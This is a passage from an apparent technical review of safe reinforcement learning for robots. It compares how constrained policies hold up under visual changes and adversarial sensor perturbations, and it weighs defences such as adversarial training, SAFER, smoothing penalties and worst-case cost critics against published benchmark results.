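| All three | 0.817 / 3.21 | 0.903 / 0.41 | 0.589 / 12.50 |

On the first task, the constrained policy met its cost limit in the original scenes but exceeded it under all four visual changes. Zhang and colleagues set the limit at about 2.32, which is 20% of the cost of a similar model trained only for success. Their conclusion that the changes have a limited effect on safety is too generous for this task, but the constrained policy was still far safer than the unconstrained model, which had a cost of 12.4 without any visual change.

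Results on the other tasks are mixed. On the task of picking up an object, new colours raised the cost almost fivefold, but changing everything at once, including colours, barely raised it. Either the averages are noisy or the colour changes were not equally severe in the two tests. On the combined task, new colours raised the cost by 71%, while changes to lighting and material appear to have lowered it slightly. But another table in the paper gives the original cost as 8.08, which would turn those small decreases into small increases.

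Further tests suggest that a higher cost does not always mean an unseen hazard. On the first task, random image noise raised the cost to 2.64 and left success at 0.820. Changing only the sentence structure of the instruction raised the cost to 3.96, higher than any of the visual changes did, and left success at 0.829, although every hazard was as visible as before.

A much larger visual change had the opposite effect. In 81 new types of scene, from shops to hospitals, the policy's success rate averaged only 0.39 and its cost only 1.0. The cost may be low because the scenes contain fewer hazards, but the robot may also have become more passive. Zhang and colleagues observed that it often stops exploring after a while when it cannot complete a task. A robot that can no longer navigate may therefore be safer than one that still navigates using slightly wrong features.

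Tayal and Nambi (2026), in *ShieldVLA*, compared the SafeVLA method with their own under new colours and lighting. ShieldVLA trains a critic to estimate whether the robot can still avoid a violation. In situations that the critic considers safe, training pursues only reward, and elsewhere it pursues only safety. The tests used three unfamiliar obstacle or scene colours and two unfamiliar kinds of light, with 200 runs for each variant. These are average costs:

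| Task | Method | No change | Colour | Lighting | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wheeled robot, navigation | SafeVLA | 14.6 | 22.6 | 22.7 | 22.7 |
| Wheeled robot, navigation | ShieldVLA | 6.9 | 7.8 | 5.7 | 10.7 |
| Household robot, navigation | SafeVLA | 1.82 | 3.42 | 2.33 | 3.27 |
| Household robot, navigation | ShieldVLA | 1.44 | 1.17 | 0.91 | 0.77 |
| Household robot, fetching | SafeVLA | 8.98 | 15.1 | 8.33 | 12.66 |
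| Household robot, fetching | ShieldVLA | 5.50 | 6.20 | 6.33 | 7.18 |

For the wheeled robot, any visual change removed the benefit of SafeVLA's constrained training, raising the cost to that of a model trained without a safety constraint (22.2 in the original scenes). The household results closely match those of Zhang and colleagues, who also found that changes in colour did more harm than changes in lighting.

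The wheeled-robot experiment comes closest to testing the vanishing-hazard hypothesis. The robot must reach a red or yellow ball without entering the area around a cylinder. Recolouring the obstacle or the scene should hide the hazard more than the goal, while dim or warm light affects both. If the hypothesis explained the violations, recolouring should lead to higher costs than the lighting changes, but the costs are practically equal. The household results fit the hypothesis better, although the colour changes there may not have been confined to hazards. The success rates cannot show whether the hypothesis is correct, because Tayal and Nambi count a run as successful only if it has no violations.

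ShieldVLA's cost even fell on household navigation. Tayal and Nambi suggest that its critic becomes more conservative when the image is unfamiliar and steers the policy away from danger. But they also state that the policy runs without this shield after training, so the critic cannot be steering it during these tests. The policy may instead have learned to stay farther from obstacles.

Both studies used indoor simulators. They tested each kind of change at a few fixed settings, so they cannot show how cost grows with severity. The Distracting Control Suite does show how reward changes with severity.

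### Remedies that could remove the hazard

Augmentation trains the network on altered copies of its images so that it learns to treat them alike. Random cropping and shifting are common choices, and LS3 and CRAX each use one of them. But when a camera faces forward, an object's position in the image indicates its direction. In an image 64 pixels wide with a 90-degree field of view, a four-pixel shift changes the apparent sideways position of an object two metres ahead by about 25 cm. Ignoring that difference does little harm when the agent is heading for a large goal, but could matter when it passes close to a hazard. Randomising colours is even riskier if the agent must identify hazards by colour.

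Masking removes the parts of an image that seem irrelevant. *DeGuV* (2025) learns a mask that keeps the pixels needed to estimate the value of actions. If that value includes only reward, the mask can remove a hazard that does not affect reward, such as a painted boundary or a vase beside the target. *Reimagination with Test-time Observation Interventions* (2025) instead edits out unfamiliar distractions while the robot is in use, but an unfamiliar object on the floor could also be an obstacle.

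Other methods train the features themselves to ignore distractions. One approach, called bisimulation, treats two states as similar if they give similar rewards and lead to similar states. The standard distance between states $s$ and $u$ is

$$d(s,u) = \max_a \left\{ |r(s,a) - r(u,a)| + \gamma\, W_d\left(P(\cdot \mid s,a),\, P(\cdot \mid u,a)\right) \right\},$$

where $W_d$ measures how far apart the possible next states are. Take two identical corridors, one with a forbidden zone painted on the floor. The robot can drive through the zone at full speed, so rewards and movements are the same in both. The distance is therefore zero, and an encoder trained to match it may give both corridors the same features. Adding a term for the difference in cost, $w\,|c(s,a) - c(u,a)|$, would keep them apart. The cost-prediction term in Safe SLAC serves a similar purpose, but as the earlier calculation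 shows, it may be weak when violations are rare.

The evidence for these remedies is much more about reward than cost. MInCo's scores are rewards, and in CRAX every camera-based agent used random shifts, so the results don't show whether the shifts helped. More varied training did reduce cost in SafeVLA. A version trained in single rooms without the deliberately hazardous layouts had a cost of 5.01, compared with 1.85 for the full method, but both were tested in scenes without added visual changes.

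Zhang and colleagues avoided much of the problem on a real two-armed robot by using a pretrained vision system to convert camera images into object positions and orientations, which they gave to the policy. The robot avoided obstacles much as it had in simulation, but they did not test whether a policy using features learned from simulated images would remain safe with a real camera. A separate vision module like theirs can also be certified on its own.

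## Training constrained policies under attack

The most direct defence is to train a policy on the kind of false observations it may face. Liu and colleagues did this on their six simulated robot tasks and greatly reduced the cost that attacks could cause. On three of the tasks, the better of their two versions kept the average cost within budget under all five attacks they tried. However, the training reduced the reward that policies earned when not under attack by 10% to 56%. Training on random noise usually reduced this reward far less, but gave little protection against an attacker who searches for harmful errors.

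### How a round of training works

The method, ADV-PPOL, is PPO-Lagrangian with an attacker in the training loop. Each round has five steps:

1. The policy runs in the simulator. At each step, the attacker replaces the true state $s$ with a false observation $\tilde s$ within the perturbation limit, and the policy chooses its action from $\tilde s$. The simulator moves on from $s$ and records the actual reward and cost.
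2. PPO updates the policy, favouring actions that turned out better than expected.
3. The multiplier $\lambda$, the price of cost, adjusts to the cost of the attacked runs.
4. The reward critic and the cost critic learn from the recorded steps. They serve only to guide the attacker.
5. The limit $\epsilon$ increases by a fixed amount until it reaches its final value, and the attacker continues with the new limit and the new critics.

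In the second step, "better than expected" combines reward and cost, in effect as

$$A = \frac{A_r - \lambda A_c}{1+\lambda},$$

where $A_r$ and $A_c$ are the amounts by which the reward and cost after an action exceeded the prediction for that state. With $\lambda = 4$, excess cost counts four times as much as excess reward. The division keeps the updates at a similar size as $\lambda$ grows. Both amounts come from attacked runs, so the policy also pays for violations that the attacker provoked.

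### Which updates use the true state

The simulator knows both the true state and the false observation, and different parts of the algorithm learn from different ones:

| What the algorithm updates | Input | Assumption about later steps |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | False observation | The attack continues |
| Price of cost $\lambda$ | Total cost of the attacked runs | The attack continues |
| Predicted reward and cost of a state | True state | The attack continues |
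| Critics that guide the attacker | True state | The attack stops |

The policy has to learn from the false observation because that is what it will act on. Suppose the car is travelling at 1.48, the reading is 1.43, and the policy opens the throttle and breaks the speed limit of 1.5. The update makes that throttle setting less likely at a reading of 1.43, so the policy learns to accelerate less when the reading could be too low. If the update used the true speed, the policy would learn to accelerate less at a reading of 1.48 and might still open the throttle too far at 1.43.

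The predictions in the third row can use the true state because the policy does not need them after training. The assumption in the last row causes the gap in the safety guarantee described earlier.

Venkatesh, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Pessimistic-Behavior / Greedy-Target Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations*, tested what happens when an attack affects how an agent collects experience but not what it learns from that experience. Their agents use Q-learning, which estimates the value of every action in every state and normally takes the highest-valued one. The task has no separate safety cost. On a grid of 25 cells, the agent loses 1 point for each move, gains 10 for reaching the gold and loses 10 for stepping on the bomb. The attacker can report the agent's position as a cell next to the true one.

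One agent gathered its data under attack but updated its values with the true current and next cells. It did little better than an agent with no defence. Venkatesh and colleagues took each agent's lowest return across 21 trained attackers and a run with no attack. Averaged over 500 training runs, this was −950 for the agent trained under attack and −969 for the undefended one. This makes sense because the outcome of a move depends on the true cell, not the reported one. With enough data, the agent therefore learns correct values for a world without attackers, however it gathered that data.

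Most of the protection came from a more cautious way of choosing actions after training. The cautious rule tracks every cell the agent could be in and picks the action with the best worst-case value. Applied to the same agent's learned values, it improved the average from −950 to −848. An agent that also used worst-case values in its updates reached −744. But caution greatly lowered scores on this small grid when there was no attack. That last agent scored −687, compared with 7 for the undefended one, because it often wandered until the 1,000-step limit. On a continuous version of the grid, with relatively smaller errors, the cautious agent scored 3.7 without an attack, close to the undefended agent's 4.1. It scored 2.0 under an attack that reduced the undefended agent to −20.8.

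ADV-PPOL has no such rule at test time, so the trained policy itself must be robust. ADV-PPOL's policy update makes this possible by linking each false observation to what happened after the policy acted on it.

### Why the attack starts weak

Liu and colleagues raise $\epsilon$ gradually because a strong attacker at the start may keep the policy from exploring and make it too conservative. An untrained policy often breaks the limits, and a full-strength attack adds to the violations. The penalty weight on cost then rises until the policy does best by barely moving. A car that stands still is safe under any attack, but it gathers no experience of driving fast within the limit.

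When $\epsilon$ increases gradually, the policy first learns the task from nearly correct observations and then slowly becomes more cautious. If the increase on Car-Run lasted for all 100 rounds, $\epsilon$ would grow by only 0.0005 per round. The delay also gives the critics time to learn, since an attacker guided by untrained critics perturbs observations in arbitrary directions. The paper's results include no run with a constant $\epsilon$, so it is unclear how much the schedule contributes.

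### The maximum-reward attacker as a training partner

An attacker that tries to raise a safe policy's reward pushes the policy to exceed the cost limit for more reward, which ordinary training also favours. A policy trained against this attacker incurs the cost of that behaviour and has to become cautious enough to stay within the limit even when false observations push it to go over.

Liu and colleagues trained one set of policies against the maximum-cost attacker and another against the maximum-reward attacker. Each entry below gives the reward without an attack, then the costs under the maximum-cost and maximum-reward attacks. The budget is 5, and $\epsilon$ is the same in training and testing.

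| Task | Undefended | Trained against maximum-cost | Trained against maximum-reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car-Run | 561; 184 / 184 | 506; 0.0 / 0.0 | 498; 0.0 / 0.0 |
| Drone-Run | 346; 79 / 79 | 263; 3.0 / 13.5 | 226; 3.6 / 6.6 |
| Ant-Run | 703; 66 / 121 | 615; 2.2 / 5.3 | 596; 1.0 / 1.6 |
| Car-Circle | 447; 39 / 89 | 270; 1.4 / 9.0 | 275; 2.2 / 1.7 |
| Drone-Circle | 707; 24 / 20 | 310; 0.9 / 11.2 | 358; 6.8 / 2.4 |
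| Ant-Circle | 187; 67 / 81 | 122; 1.9 / 9.0 | 123; 5.7 / 3.0 |

Training against the maximum-reward attacker worked better overall than training against the maximum-cost attacker. It produced policies with a lower worst-case cost across the two attacks on every task except Car-Run, where both sets of policies had almost no cost. The policies trained against the maximum-reward attacker stayed within budget under both attacks on three tasks, while those trained against the maximum-cost attacker did so only on Car-Run. The choice of attacker had little consistent effect on reward.

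### What the protection costs in reward

Robust training reduced the unattacked reward least on Car-Run, by about 10%, and most on Drone-Circle, by 56% when trained against the maximum-cost attacker. Under the maximum-cost attack, this drone earns a reward of 394, compared with 153 for the undefended one. The training would raise the drone's average reward only if attacks affected more than about 62% of runs, so the main reason to use it is safety.

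On Car-Run, part of the lost reward comes from driving further below the speed limit. The undefended policy earns 561 while driving just within the limit, and the attack raises this to 625. The policy trained against the maximum-cost attack earns 506 without an attack and 553 under attack, so it probably stays just below the limit. It also reacts less to the attack, gaining 47 points instead of 64. Slower driving alone might not have been enough, because a 64-point gain would have raised its reward to 570, above the undefended policy's 561.

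A comparison with FOCOPS also suggests that the training does more than slow the car down. The undefended FOCOPS policy earned a reward of 509 without an attack, almost the same as the attack-trained policy, but the maximum-cost attack raised its cost to 27. Its reward under that attack was only 540, so its car was probably slower on average than the attack-trained car and still exceeded the limit some of the time. The attack-trained car may hold a steadier speed.

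Training under attack also worked for FOCOPS, which lost less reward than PPO-Lagrangian. On Car-Run, the unattacked reward fell by 4% to 7%, and the costs under both critic-based attacks fell below 1. On Car-Circle, the version trained against the maximum-reward attacker earned a reward of 306, compared with 304 for the undefended version, and its cost under attack was below 2, down from 31 to 49. FOCOPS was already more cautious than PPO-Lagrangian on both tasks, so it may have had less reward to lose.

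### Training on random noise

A much simpler option is to add uniform random noise to the observations during training, with no attacker or critics. Liu and colleagues included this as a baseline:

| Task | Reward without attack | Cost under random noise: undefended | Cost under random noise: noise-trained | Noise-trained, maximum-cost / maximum-reward attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car-Run | 557 | 16.7 | 1.0 | 184 / 184 |
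| Drone-Run | 343 | 20.5 | 1.2 | 0.0 / 33 |
| Ant-Run | 698 | 2.2 | 2.0 | 55 / 81 |
| Car-Circle | 430 | 29.6 | 2.1 | 71 / 95 |
| Drone-Circle | 729 | 14.3 | 7.3 | 13 / 23 |
| Ant-Circle | 140 | 4.9 | 3.7 | 36 / 55 |

Noise training works well against the kind of noise used in training. It brought the cost within budget on three of the four tasks where noise had made the undefended policy unsafe, and on those three it reduced the reward without an attack by less than 4%. For a robot that faces only independent sensor noise, this is a much better tradeoff than training against an attacker. The earlier robot examples suggest that it would probably help less against a constant bias or a slow drift.

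The protection was poor against deliberate attacks. On Car-Run, the cost stayed at 184, although the attack now raised the reward to 584 instead of 625. The car probably exceeded the speed limit by less, but on just as many steps.

In Car-Circle, noise training even raised the cost under MAD, the attack that changes the policy's action as much as possible, from 4.9 for the undefended policy to 104. The undefended car lost most of its reward under this attack, presumably because it no longer followed the circle. The noise-trained car kept more of its reward (337 compared with 181), so it probably stayed near the circle, where it could keep crossing the boundaries.

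The Drone-Run row shows why a defence needs to be tested against more than one attack. The maximum-cost attack left the noise-trained drone with almost no cost, but the maximum-reward attack raised its cost to 33.

### Computing time and stability

The attacker has to search for a false observation at every training step. At 10 milliseconds each, the 64 million searches for Ant-Circle would take more than seven days if run one after another. Liu and colleagues report training times from four hours on Car-Run to seven days on Ant-Circle, with four processors per agent.

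They also warn that training under attack may be unstable on complex problems. Drone-Run shows some sign of this. The standard deviation of the reward was 2.7 for the undefended policy and 74 for the policy trained against the maximum-reward attacker, so some training runs probably produced much more cautious policies than others.

The same group's later results suggest that the outcome can vary a lot between experiments. In *Towards Robust and Safe Reinforcement Learning with Benign Off-policy Data*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2023) trained ADV-PPOL again on Drone-Run with the maximum-cost attacker and the same $\epsilon$. Its cost under the maximum-reward attack was 0.55, compared with 13.5 in the original paper. Both figures are averages over five seeds, so the difference could come from chance or from different settings.

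### Attacks the policy has not met

A policy trained against one attacker may still be vulnerable to another. Both of Liu and colleagues' adversarially trained policies kept average costs below 1 on Car-Run and Car-Circle under combined attacks, which weight the reward and cost critics in different proportions. But these attacks closely resemble the ones used in training. MAD is less similar, and on Drone-Circle it raised the cost to 7.6 for the policy trained against the maximum-cost attacker and 12.3 for the other. Both costs were over budget, though far below the undefended policy's 42.

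Fan and colleagues found that adversarial training gave inconsistent protection against their demonstration-guided attack. Protection may also fail when $\epsilon$ is larger than it was in training, because a margin that fits errors of 0.05 may be too small for errors of 0.10. The next section compares adversarial training with other defences.

One response is to train against a stronger attacker. *Robust Driving Control for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) replaces the critic-guided search with an attacker that learns to cause safety failures over several steps. At each step, the attacker chooses a harmful action for the car, and a gradient search looks for an observation error within $\epsilon$ that leads the driving policy towards that action. The maximum-cost attacker also looks ahead, but it chooses each error as if it were the last, while the learned attacker can plan how several errors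 will add up. Training against a stronger attacker is harder, so the method constrains how the driving policy learns. In one example, the car braked safely but then accelerated at the end when the policy was trained without such a constraint, whereas with the constraint it kept braking and avoided a collision.

As training makes the policy safer, the cost critic has fewer violations to learn from and may miss the most harmful errors. An attacker that relies on this critic would then weaken, making the policy appear robust. Keeping old data helps because it includes violations from early in training. Using the maximum-reward attacker also helps because it does not need the cost critic. Liu and colleagues (2023) still list accurate cost critics for sparse violations over long runs as an unsolved problem.

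### Training without attacking the robot

ADV-PPOL provokes violations on purpose, which is acceptable in a simulator but dangerous on a real car. The 2023 paper proposes SAFER, which learns from ordinary runs and uses the attacker only on stored data. SAFER builds on CVPO, which is off-policy, so it can reuse data from earlier versions of the policy.

SAFER alternates between two stages. It first works out how the policy should act in each stored state by reweighting the current policy's actions:

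$$q^*(a \mid s) \propto \pi_{\text{old}}(a \mid s)\, \exp\left(\frac{Q_r(s,a) - \lambda Q_c(s,a)}{\eta}\right).$$

Actions with high predicted reward and low predicted cost become more likely, and $\eta$ controls how sharply. The policy network then learns to reproduce these choices whether it receives the true state or the false observation that the maximum-cost attacker would substitute. A limit on how far the action distribution may move under the false observation keeps the policy from overreacting. If the right action at a speed of 1.48 is to ease off, the network learns to ease off when given a reading of 1.43 as well, and this training doesn't require running the attack on a moving car.

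The table shows the reward without an attack and the costs under the two critic-based attacks. "Attacked CVPO" is CVPO trained like ADV-PPOL, with an attacker interfering while the robot runs.

| Task | Undefended CVPO | Attacked CVPO | SAFER | ADV-PPOL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car-Circle | 297; 57 / 39 | 0.4; 0.0 / 0.0 | 259; 0.1 / 0.3 | 300; 0.3 / 0.5 |
| Drone-Run | 347; 64 / 71 | 223; 63 / 57 | 193; 0.6 / 0.7 | 266; 1.5 / 0.6 |
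| Ant-Run | 687; 86 / 165 | 334; 75 / 68 | 496; 0.8 / 1.5 | 608; 0.6 / 1.3 |

SAFER was about as safe under attack as ADV-PPOL but earned 14% to 27% less reward when not attacked. However, during training it had fewer total violations by the time it reached a given reward. This makes training on a real machine less dangerous, but SAFER still breaks limits while it learns. Each update also takes more computation.

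Attacking CVPO directly during training failed on all three tasks. The car barely moved, and the other two robots had costs of 38 and 79 even without an attack. Applying the attacker to stored data without using SAFER's two-part learning gave similarly unsafe policies. Liu and colleagues give one reason why training on false observations alone can fail. If the attacker makes two different states look the same, the policy's behaviour on that observation doesn't determine how it would behave if it saw either state correctly. When they removed the part of SAFER that trains on true states, the average reward on Ant-Run fell from 522 to 46.

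Nakanishi, Kubo and colleagues (2024), in *Robust off-policy Reinforcement Learning via Soft Constrained Adversary*, identify another difficulty with reused data. The best attack depends on the current policy, so runs recorded with an older policy cannot directly train an attacker for the new one. Their solution is to calculate the attack afresh from the current policy and critic. They draw several candidate observations from an assumed noise distribution $p$ and favour those that lead to low-value actions:

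$$\nu(\tilde s \mid s) \propto p(\tilde s \mid s)\, \exp\left(-\frac{Q_r(s, \pi(\tilde s))}{\alpha}\right).$$

A large $\alpha$ gives almost ordinary noise, and a small one gives almost the worst candidate. The attack needs no extra simulator steps. The critic's estimates also account for the attack continuing at the next step, unlike those of the critics in ADV-PPOL. The method protects only reward. A version for safety could favour candidates with a high predicted cost instead, but it would depend even more on an accurate cost critic.

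### The claim of 80% fewer violations

In *Robust Adversarial Training for Sequential Decision Making in Safety-Critical Cyber-Physical Systems*, Amiri (2026) reports over 80% fewer safety violations than strong baselines with a method called RADAR. Its attacker is a recurrent network that uses information from earlier steps to coordinate its perturbations over time. Training alternates between two attacker updates and one policy update. With five attacker updates, the attacker adapted too closely to the current policy and training became unstable.

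RADAR's two tests provide little evidence about the problem studied here. In the lane-keeping test, the attacker changes the steering command rather than the policy's observations. Only the other test, in which the policy controls voltages in a simulated power grid, uses false sensor readings. The description of that test is also inconsistent. The policy supposedly has 18 inputs, but the voltages at 14 points and the outputs of six generators already make 20, before counting the loads.

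In both tests, the safest behaviour also earns the most reward. The car earns the most in the centre of its lane, and the grid controller earns the most by keeping voltages near their normal value. A policy therefore gains no extra reward by breaking the limits, and an attack that makes it unsafe also lowers its reward.

RADAR's attacker earns points for lowering reward and for raising cost, with a weight of 0.5 on cost. These goals conflict on Car-Run. Based on the undefended policy's results, an attack that makes the car speed would score 28 points (half the cost of 184, minus the 64 points of reward the car gains). An attack that slows the car down would score about 64 and cause no violations. An attacker trained this way would probably learn to slow the car down, so the policy would get little practice against attacks that cause violations.

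The baselines also make the 80% hard to interpret. Five of the seven have no safety constraint, so RADAR could have far fewer violations than those five simply because it penalises violations. The fairest comparison is with RSRL, which combines a safety constraint with a memoryless attacker. But the strongest test attack comes from the same kind of recurrent attacker that RADAR trained against, which gives RADAR an advantage over a policy that has not trained against one.

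## Smoothing the policy and estimating worst-case cost without an attacker

Attacking the robot's observations at every training step is slow, and the resulting policy may withstand only the attacks it trained against. Two other defences can work without attacks during training. Smoothness regularisation penalises a policy for acting differently when its observation changes slightly. A worst-case cost critic estimates the highest cost an attacker could cause, and training then applies the cost budget to that estimate.

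Liu and colleagues found that smoothing rarely kept policies within budget in their experiments. However, a smoothed policy had the lowest costs in a 2026 comparison of defences. The worst-case critic suits the problem better, but the main evidence for it comes from one paper with an apparent error in a key formula and some results that are hard to believe.

### A penalty for changing the action

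Zhang and colleagues devised the smoothness penalty in 2020 for ordinary reinforcement learning. Liu and colleagues added it to PPO-Lagrangian and called the result SA-PPOL. In each round, the policy runs on correct observations. An attacker then computes a false observation $\tilde s$ for every recorded state $s$, and training minimises

$$L = L_{\text{PPO-Lagrangian}} + \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\left[\pi(\cdot \mid s)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid \tilde s)\right],$$

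where $\beta$ sets the weight of the penalty. The update treats the action distribution at the true state as a fixed target and changes only the response to the false observation. Suppose the car's average throttle is 0.6 at a reading of 1.48 and 0.8 at 1.43, with a spread of 0.2. The penalty is $0.2^2/(2 \times 0.2^2) = 0.5$. If the throttle at 1.43 falls to 0.7, the penalty falls to 0.125.

The original version chooses $\tilde s$ with the action-difference attack (MAD). Liu and colleagues also tried the maximum-cost and maximum-reward attacks. In all three versions, the robot never receives the false observations while it runs, so the cost weight $\lambda$ responds only to violations in unattacked runs. Once those violations stop, nothing in the training pushes the policy to stay further from the limit. ADV-PPOL, the adversarial training method, does push the policy further from the limit,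 because it penalizes violations that the attacker causes.

### Why the maximum-reward version can stop learning

The maximum-reward version failed to learn three of the six tasks. On Drone-Run, it produced the policy mentioned earlier that barely moved.

Liu and colleagues explain that the penalty makes the policy's actions at high-reward observations more like its actions at lower-reward ones. Suppose training has just taught a slow car to accelerate harder when its observed speed is 1.00. When the true speed is 1.04, the attacker reports a speed of 1.00 because the policy's action there earns more reward. The penalty then makes the action at 1.00 more like the weaker one at 1.04, which undoes the improvement. MAD selects large action differences whether they help or hurt, so it doesn't single out improvements.

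The maximum-cost version can fail for the same reason, because costly actions often earn more reward. It learned nothing useful on Ant-Circle, and its reward on Ant-Run averaged 383 with a standard deviation of 257, so some training runs probably failed. In Yan and Sun's hybrid-car experiments, the only controller that failed to learn its task was also trained with both the smoothness penalty and the maximum-reward attack.

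### Smoothing helped against noise but seldom against attacks

Each entry gives the reward without an attack, then the costs under the maximum-cost and maximum-reward attacks. The budget is 5, and $\epsilon$ is 0.05 for the car and 0.025 for the other robots.

| Task | Undefended | Smoothed with MAD | Smoothed with maximum-cost | Smoothed with maximum-reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car-Run | 561; 184 / 184 | 534; 14 / 12 | 552; 3.3 / 2.7 | 549; 26 / 24 |
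| Drone-Run | 346; 79 / 79 | 339; 52 / 43 | 223; 23 / 21 | Failed |
| Ant-Run | 703; 66 / 121 | 700; 71 / 123 | 383; 34 / 39 | Failed |
| Car-Circle | 447; 39 / 89 | 436; 126 / 94 | 439; 91 / 88 | 420; 99 / 84 |
| Drone-Circle | 707; 24 / 20 | 600; 73 / 20 | 480; 55 / 37 | 336; 52 / 52 |
| Ant-Circle | 187; 67 / 81 | 198; 76 / 82 | Failed | Failed |

Of the 14 combinations that learned the task, only the maximum-cost version on Car-Run stayed within budget under both attacks. It lost less than 2% of its unattacked reward, while adversarial training lost about 10%.

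On Car-Circle, all three smoothed versions had more than twice the undefended policy's cost under the maximum-cost attack. They also kept more of their reward, so their cars probably stayed closer to the circle and kept crossing the boundaries while the undefended car drifted away.

Smoothing did help against random noise. The MAD version lowered the cost under noise from 16.7 to 0.0 on Car-Run, from 29.6 to 5.1 on Car-Circle and from 14.3 to 3.2 on Drone-Circle. The maximum-cost version lowered it to about 2 or less on all three tasks.

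The simple speed controller from the section on sensor noise shows why the two results can differ. Let the controller aim for a speed of 1.47 and correct a fraction $k$ of the measured gap at each step:

$$v_{t+1} = v_t + k\left(1.47 - (v_t + n_t)\right).$$

A smaller $k$ makes the controller smoother. With independent noise between −0.075 and 0.075, lowering $k$ from 0.1 to 0.02 reduces the standard deviation of the true speed from 0.010 to 0.004. But if the reading is always 0.05 too low, the speed settles at 1.52 for either value of $k$. The smoother controller takes 46 steps instead of 9 to pass the limit of 1.5, but then stays above it. An attack on Car-Run probably pushes the speed reading down at nearly every step, so it acts more like the constant error than like noise.

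### The 2026 comparison of defences

Fan and colleagues tested the defended policies that Liu and colleagues had released, using their own demonstration-guided attack, and reached nearly the opposite ranking. These are average episode costs at $\epsilon = 0.10$, from 50 runs of one trained policy per entry:

| Training | Car-Circle | Drone-Circle | Drone-Run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 96.8 | 43.2 | 65.6 |
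| Random noise | 71.9 | 46.7 | 259.2 |
| Adversarial, maximum-cost | 65.1 | 43.2 | 108.2 |
| Adversarial, maximum-reward | 66.6 | 29.1 | 210.3 |
| Smoothed with MAD | 56.1 | 15.3 | 28.6 |
| Smoothed with maximum-cost | 0.8 | 9.9 | 0.0 |
| Smoothed with maximum-reward | 31.3 | 13.8 | Excluded (reward near zero) |

Smoothing lowered the cost on all three tasks, and the maximum-cost version had the lowest cost on each. Adversarial training helped only moderately on Car-Circle and appears to have made the drone less safe on Drone-Run.

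Larger errors than in training may explain part of the reversal. The limit was twice the training limit for the car and four times for the drone, so a margin learned against the smaller errors may not have been enough. Fan and colleagues also ran the comparison at 0.05 and 0.20 but tabulate only the results for 0.10. The results at 0.05 would show whether the adversarially trained cars fail against this attack even within their training limit.

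A larger $\epsilon$ cannot explain why the smoothed Car-Circle policy did so much better than in the original experiments, where this version had an average cost of 91 under the maximum-cost attack at half the $\epsilon$. The released policy is also unlikely to be an unusually good one if it was among the five behind that average. One policy with almost no cost would have pushed the standard deviation to at least 45, and the paper gives 17 (assuming that this figure includes differences between training runs).

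The change of attack is therefore the more likely reason. The demonstration-guided attack looks one step ahead, and a smooth policy's action barely changes in one step. The maximum-cost attack uses a critic that estimates cost over many steps, so it may find small changes that add up. Fan and colleagues report the defended policies' costs only under their own attack and random noise, so the policy with a cost of 0.8 could still greatly exceed its budget under the maximum-cost attack.

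They checked whether the attack failed because its learned models were poor. The models fitted the defended policies about as well as the undefended ones, and an attack using the smoothed policy's real gradients raised the policy's Car-Circle cost only to 7.5, slightly over the training budget of 5 but far below the undefended policy's cost.

On Drone-Run, the figure of 65.6 understates how unsafe the undefended policy is, because the attack used a poor stand-in for this policy and did less harm than even random noise. The table therefore can't show that adversarial training made the drone less safe, but both adversarially trained drones were very unsafe at this $\epsilon$.

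A simpler possible explanation for the smoothed drone's zero cost is that it flew slowly. Fan and colleagues report that protection came with a lower unattacked reward on Drone-Run, 553 compared with 1,137, apparently for the maximum-cost version. Reward on this task comes mostly from distance covered, so the drone was probably flying at about half speed, where an error of 0.10 would not take it near the speed limit. The Drone-Circle column is also hard to interpret, because the comparison doesn't include the number of runs that ended early.

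Fan and colleagues also tested whether a policy's owner could protect it by spoiling the recordings that the attacker learns from. They added noise to the recorded observations or actions, or replaced a quarter or half of the runs with random behaviour. On Drone-Circle, this reduced the cost caused by the attack in 14 of 15 conditions, but a policy trained to imitate the spoiled recordings earned a reward of at most 387, compared with 740 from clean recordings. On Drone-Run, spoiling the recordings made the attack cause between 2.4 and 25 times as much cost at $\epsilon$ up to 0.10. Withholding a defended policy's recordings may not help either, because attacks learned from recordings of undefended policies still beat random noise against defended ones in 40 of 54 conditions.

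### Perturbations linked over time

Standard attacks may change an error completely from one step to the next. Liang, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Game-Theoretic Robust RL Handles Temporally-Coupled Perturbations*, give the example of an attacker who makes the wind blow hard to the southeast and then, one step later, to the northwest. They argue that training against such unrealistic changes can make a policy too cautious, and add a second limit. If $p_t = \tilde s_t - s_t$ is the perturbation at step $t$, then

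$$\|p_t\| \leq \epsilon \qquad \text{and} \qquad \|p_{t+1} - p_t\| \leq \bar\epsilon.$$

They usually set $\bar\epsilon$ to a fifth of $\epsilon$. With $\epsilon = 0.05$, a speed error then takes at least ten steps to move from −0.05 to 0.05. The second limit has no effect once $\bar\epsilon$ reaches $2\epsilon$, because two perturbations within the first limit can differ by at most $2\epsilon$.

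Linking can only take options away from an attacker, so the worst linked attack never does more damage than the worst ordinary one. A linked attack can still do more damage than the ordinary attacks researchers find, because the search covers fewer possibilities and favours steady pressure in one direction. The paper's defence, GRAD, considers only reward. It builds up a collection of policies and a collection of attackers, training each new policy against a mixture of the existing attackers and each new attacker against a mixture of the policies.

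Xu and colleagues brought linked perturbations to constrained policies with TCRL, which they presented at the AAMAS conference in 2026. In their version, the limit on change grows with the size of the previous perturbation:

$$\bar\epsilon_t = \bar\epsilon_{t-1} + \alpha\,\|p_{t-1}\|, \qquad 0 < \alpha < 1.$$

The limit never shrinks, so the link eventually disappears. Suppose $\epsilon$ is 0.05, $\bar\epsilon$ starts at 0.01, $\alpha$ is 0.1 and the attacker always uses the full 0.05. The limit then grows by 0.005 per step and reaches $2\epsilon$ after 18 steps. For the rest of a 200-step run, the attacker is an ordinary one. The appendix also uses the growing $\bar\epsilon_t$ as the limit on the perturbation itself, which contradicts the main text's statement that all the attackers share the same fixed $\epsilon$.

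### A critic that assumes the attack continues

TCRL's main component is a critic $\underline{Q}_c$ for the worst-case cost. Let $\Omega(s)$ be the set of actions that an attacker could make the policy take in state $s$ by showing it any observation within $\epsilon$. The critic should learn to match the target

$$y_t = c_t + \gamma \max_{a' \in \Omega(s_{t+1})} \underline{Q}_c(s_{t+1}, a').$$

The worst-case critic estimates cost on the assumption that the attacker will also choose every later action, unlike the critic behind the maximum-cost attack. For the delivery robot on a slope, the worst-case critic estimates that switching off the motor at the gate has a cost of 9, compared with an ordinary critic's estimate of 0.9.

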